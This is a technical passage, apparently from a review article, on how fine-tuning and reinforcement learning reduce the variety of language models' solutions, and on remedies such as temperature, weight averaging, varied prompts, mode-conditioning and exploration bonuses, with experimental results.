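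The simplest remedy is a higher temperature, but this makes unlikely tokens more probable everywhere, including where only one token is right. Suppose a model chooses between two methods for each problem and picks its favourite 99% of the time. The favourite works on half of a benchmark's problems, and the other method works on the rest. The model then writes 100 routine tokens, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, and a single wrong one ruins the answer. With two possible tokens at every step, the results are:

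| Temperature | Problems that suit the favourite, one sample | Other problems, one sample | Other problems, at least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 1.6% | 66% |

The higher temperature makes the model try its second method more than four times as often, but it cuts the chance of getting all the routine tokens right from 90% to 37%. This helps a user who draws 64 samples and has a perfect verifier, but it reduces the average accuracy of a single answer by more than half.

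Dang and colleagues found the same trade-off in a real model. They plotted how error rates varied across GSM8K problems for the last SFT checkpoint of Gemma-2-2B. At their usual temperature, the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed most problems. At temperature 1.5, fewer problems fell at these extremes and the variance dropped, but the average error rose. Min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one, didn't remove the trade-off. At temperature 1.6, no min-p threshold gave a pass@1 as high as the best result at temperature 1.

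### What an ideal sampler would find

Dang and colleagues compared common sampling methods with an ideal sampler that tries a model's most probable final answers without repeats. The ideal sampler would raise pass@4 on GSM8K from 67% to 83%. Three common ways of cutting off unlikely tokens, including min-p, left it at 67%. The model therefore gives some probability to correct answers that ordinary sampling often misses in four attempts.

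This doesn't show that a collapse is reversible, because the gap is no larger after more fine-tuning. The 67% and 83% are the best results from any SFT checkpoint. At the last checkpoint of Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary sampling solved 65% and the ideal sampler would solve 81%. Both gaps are about 17 points before rounding. Ideal sampling would help both early and late checkpoints but wouldn't remove the difference between them.

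Users can approximate the ideal sampler by drawing many samples, grouping them by final answer, and checking only the few most common answers. This helps when checking takes a lot of work, such as when a person must read each answer, but it doesn't reduce the amount of sampling.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 experiments that users can't repair a collapse at inference alone, but the only remedy they tried on the collapsed models was suppressing the written reasoning. They varied the temperature only for the pretrained model. Their conclusion is compatible with the ideal-sampling estimate because they measured how much whole responses differed in meaning, while an ideal sampler could find another final answer without finding another method. Neither result shows whether a collapsed model can still use methods it no longer samples.

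### Methods the model can still carry out

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested this directly with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model had stopped finding. They grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operator, such as "4 ×".

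They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, and drew 320 samples for each of 150 test problems. The pretrained model rarely followed the answer format, so the fairest comparison starts at step 50:

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Share of all valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 11.1% |

The PPO model became much more accurate while losing two-thirds of its solutions. Even on 58 problems that it solved at both checkpoints, the share of solutions it found fell from 56% to 29%, so the loss didn't come only from failing harder problems. A separate model, trained by GRPO, lost 43% of its solutions.

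The researchers then supplied the opening of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. This raised the step-275 model's completion rate on a chosen group of solutions from 1.8% to 21.2%, compared with 11.3% for the step-50 model. Another test used 28 openings that led to solutions at step 50 but never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. Given these openings, the later model completed the solutions 53% of the time, about as often as the earlier one (48%), so it could still carry out solutions that it had stopped starting on its own.

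Results on Countdown overstate how much an opening helps, because only six to ten tokens of calculation remain after it. But a similar test on ordinary mathematics also worked. Zhou and Li took first calculations that only the pretrained model had used and gave them to models trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models then reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500.

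One GSM8K problem illustrates such a loss. A baker plans to make twice as many cookies as last year, makes 15 extra, drops five and has 110 left. A pretrained Qwen2.5 model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After reinforcement learning, it worked backwards in none of its 64 answers and set up an equation in most of them. Losing the method didn't matter here, since both models could solve the problem. More generally, the first calculations of 7- and 14-billion-parameter models became much less varied during reinforcement learning, but their average pass@64 on six benchmarks barely changed.

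The same work complicates the finding that Olmo 3's diversity collapsed. The first calculations in Olmo 3's solutions stayed varied through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and ended slightly more varied than the pretrained Qwen model's. Karouzos and colleagues removed the visible reasoning before measuring diversity, so their scores might not reflect this kind of variety.

### Repairing a collapsed model without retraining

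Since the step-275 model could still carry out its lost solutions, Zhou and Li tried several ways of making it start them again. They drew 64 samples for each of 100 problems:

| Change to the step-275 model | Pass@1 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Force a different first operator | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
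| Mix in the step-50 model's token scores while reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
| Average layers 20–28 with the step-50 model's | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Draw half the samples from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Averaging part of the weights was the best of these methods for a user who cares about both accuracy and the number of solutions found. The averaged model found 37% more solutions than the unchanged model, with no detectable loss of accuracy. This agrees with Dang and colleagues' results from averaging SFT checkpoints. Drawing half the samples from the older model recovered the most solutions, but the older model's attempts were usually wrong.

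Another method spread the samples evenly over openings that could lead to a solution. It raised the share of solutions found by 7.7 percentage points over ordinary resampling, without using an old checkpoint. But it relied on a solver to identify those openings, and a user with such a solver wouldn't need the model to solve the puzzle. On real problems, something else would have to propose the openings.

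### Varying the prompt

Other models can make those proposals. Wang, Chen and colleagues had language models suggest ideas for solving each problem and added a different idea to the prompt for each attempt. These are the shares of problems that GPT-4o-mini solved at least once in 100 attempts:

| Benchmark | Same prompt each time | Ideas from GPT-4o-mini itself | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|
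| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 78.5% | 83.5% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval | 90.9% | 93.3% | 95.1% |

The middle column suggests that the model already had some useful alternatives and needed prompting to use them. The larger gains in the last column partly reflect other models' knowledge. The MMLU-Pro results are less informative than the others, because a model that varies its answers more will pick the right option by chance more often.

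The benefit of varying the prompts depended on their content. On MBPP, adding different problem-solving instructions raised the share of tasks solved from 82.1% to 89.9%. Giving the model different roles, such as "mentor", raised it only to 82.6%, and adding lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" lowered it slightly. Asking for "a different method" may have done so little in Countdown because it left the choice of method entirely to the same narrowed model, without suggesting a specific idea.

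Varying the prompt also improved results beyond what a higher temperature achieved alone. On HumanEval, the best result with varied instructions was 2.6% higher than the best from the unchanged prompt at any temperature. But Wang, Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much diversity GPT-4o-mini had lost in training, so we can't tell from their results how well varied prompts restore diversity after a severe collapse.

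### Training a model to switch modes

In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) divide the SFT examples by mode, meaning a general way of solving problems. They then train either a separate model on each mode or one model with the mode labeled in each prompt. At test time, they draw half the samples from each of the two modes.

If the two modes solve a problem with probabilities p₁ and p₂, an even split of k samples solves it with probability

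1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) × (1 − p₂)^(k/2).

Suppose the right mode for a problem succeeds 20% of the time and the wrong one never does. With eight samples, the result depends on how the model chooses between them:

| How the model chooses its mode | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| Uses each mode for exactly four samples | 59% |
| Chooses at random for each sample | 57% |
| Strongly prefers one mode (95%), which is right on half of the problems | 45% |
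| Always chooses the right mode | 83% |

Most of the benefit comes from keeping the model sampling from more than one mode on problems where it can't predict which is better. The exact split between modes adds little. If the model can already predict which mode a problem needs, forcing an even split makes its performance worse.

Wu and colleagues first tested this on Countdown with two modes: depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation until it fails, and breadth-first search, which compares many first steps before going further. After ordinary SFT on examples of both, models mainly used one search on many problems, even when the training data had equal numbers of each. Training a separate model for each mode raised pass@1024 by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on problems that usually only one of the searches could solve.

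For mathematics, they treated two teacher models as the two modes. Ordinary SFT on both teachers' solutions did no better than SFT on the better teacher's solutions alone. Labelling each solution with its teacher raised pass@k on MATH-500 by up to 10% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and up to 15% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the two teachers behind Olmo 3 Think. On the 2025 AIME, the mode-conditioned model needed 256 samples to match the ordinary model's result with 1,024. The exam has only 30 problems, though, and with that many attempts some correct answers could be lucky guesses.

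Developers don't need to know the modes in advance. Wu and colleagues also grouped training examples by how each would change the model's weights. The groups matched the teachers almost perfectly, and using such groups as modes improved results by up to 10% on a dataset with no labels.

The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. Models that started out mode-conditioned reached the same pass@1 as ordinary ones, but were already ahead at pass@2. This test used a separate model for each mode, so each model could have lost diversity even though the two models' combined samples remained varied.

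Training on several solutions to each problem is another way to keep several methods available. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown with one, two, four or eight solutions per problem. The share of valid solutions the model found rose from 47% with one solution per problem to 77% with eight.

Both approaches prevent a collapse but don't repair one. The clearest attempt at repair through SFT is the broader training that turned the collapsed Think model into Olmo 3 Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues report that it recovered 40% of the lost diversity for the median task.

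### Clipping and exploration in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use clipping to limit how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. A common limit is 20% in either direction. A token at 50% can then rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so rare tokens become more likely only slowly. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. A token that rises by the maximum every round then goes from 1% to 10% in 10 rounds instead of 13. The higher limit helps only with tokens that the model still samples and that earn a reward.

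Entropy methods act more directly on the spread of probability. The entropy bonus that Jin and colleagues used and the KL-Cov method from Cui and colleagues both improved accuracy on the 2024 AIME. But neither distinguishes a new way of solving a problem from a new wording of the same solution.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, reward variety in final answers instead. They first compared a model during GRPO training with its starting model, drawing the same number of samples from each on the training problems. The model in training solved problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total. It also tried fewer different answers on the problems it hadn't solved. GRPO gets no reward signal from a problem the model has never solved, so the loss of variety on those problems must have spread from the ones it had solved.

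To counter this, they count how often each final answer to a problem has appeared, N, and add a bonus of 1/√N. The bonus is 1 for an answer's first appearance, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth. This alone helped the models solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve test results, perhaps because it kept rewarding wrong answers. A better version subtracts a constant, such as 0.5, from the bonus, which pushes the model towards rare answers and away from common ones. They switch the bonus off when every answer in a group is correct but keep it when every answer is wrong, so the model can learn from all-wrong groups, which ordinary GRPO would ignore.

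A second method penalizes repeated answers within the current group, which targets variety at test time more directly. Song and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, with three random seeds. Averaged over four sets of competition-style problems, both methods beat GRPO at every number of samples from 1 to 32, early and late in training, except that the count-based method did not beat GRPO on pass@1 with Qwen early in training.

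These bonuses treat two methods that reach the same answer as identical, so they can't preserve different methods of reaching a correct answer. Results can also depend on how finely researchers distinguish between solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) studies replay, which reuses earlier answers in later training, in five domains. Most of replay's effects persisted under coarser definitions of a different solution, but the results for Python programs depended more on the definition.

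### Training for pass@k or the best of many answers

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to optimize pass@k, much as Feng Chen and colleagues did with fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies each problem's effect on the update by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's pass@1 on that problem. With k = 8, the multiplier is 7.5 at p = 0.01, 3.8 at p = 0.1 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. Noukhovitch's Never Give Up has a similar aim.

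This training doesn't directly reward a model for using different methods, and it can't help on a problem that the model never solves. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and Wu and colleagues say it can improve both pass@1 and pass@k. When Wu and colleagues ran it, starting from mode-conditioned models still gave better pass@k than starting from ordinary ones, so changing the objective didn't make up for everything that ordinary SFT had lost.

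When answers have numerical scores, a model can be trained for its best score over many samples without drawing that many for every training problem. Li and colleagues do this with Tail-Extrapolated Advantage, which applies their normal approximation for the highest scores to a small group of rollouts to predict the best score in a much larger group.

Suppose the top four of sixteen rollouts score 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the rest score 0. GRPO would make all four more likely, since they are above average. If the method targets the best of 100 samples and uses the top quarter of the scores, we calculate from its formula that the four get relative weights of about 8.4, −0.7, −1.0 and 0. The other twelve rollouts have no effect. Training therefore strongly favours the best answer and discourages the second and third best, because they would rarely be the best of 100 samples.

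Li and colleagues report that their method gets better best-of-N results than GRPO and other recent methods on instruction-following tasks, across several language models and scoring models. The method isn't designed for answers that are simply right or wrong, because their scores have no upper tail to extrapolate. Because it focuses on the very highest scores, it could also teach a model to exploit a scoring model's mistakes.

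### Costs, and what has worked after a collapse

| Remedy | Main cost | Result on a model that had already collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Less accurate single answers | Small gain in variety |
| Varied prompts | Generating useful ideas | Little from a general request; specific ideas untested |
| Averaging with an earlier checkpoint | Keeping that checkpoint | More variety, with equal or better accuracy |
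| Sampling from an earlier checkpoint | Running two models; less accurate answers on average | Largest gain in variety in Countdown |
| More SFT on broader data | Millions of examples in Olmo 3's case | About 40% of lost diversity recovered |
| Mode-conditioning | New SFT, and sometimes several models | Not tested as a repair |
| Exploration bonuses, pass@k or best-of-N training | A new or modified reinforcement learning run | Not tested as a repair |

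Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably restore diversity. It raised Olmo 3 Think's diversity only slightly, and the KL penalty and label smoothing that Aphale and Liu tried didn't fix their over-trained model. Averaging weights has the best record so far, including in the Rejuvenation method, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run. But it requires the weights of both the collapsed model and an earlier version. People who use a model only through a company's service have neither, so they can change only the prompt, the number of samples and any sampling settings the company offers.
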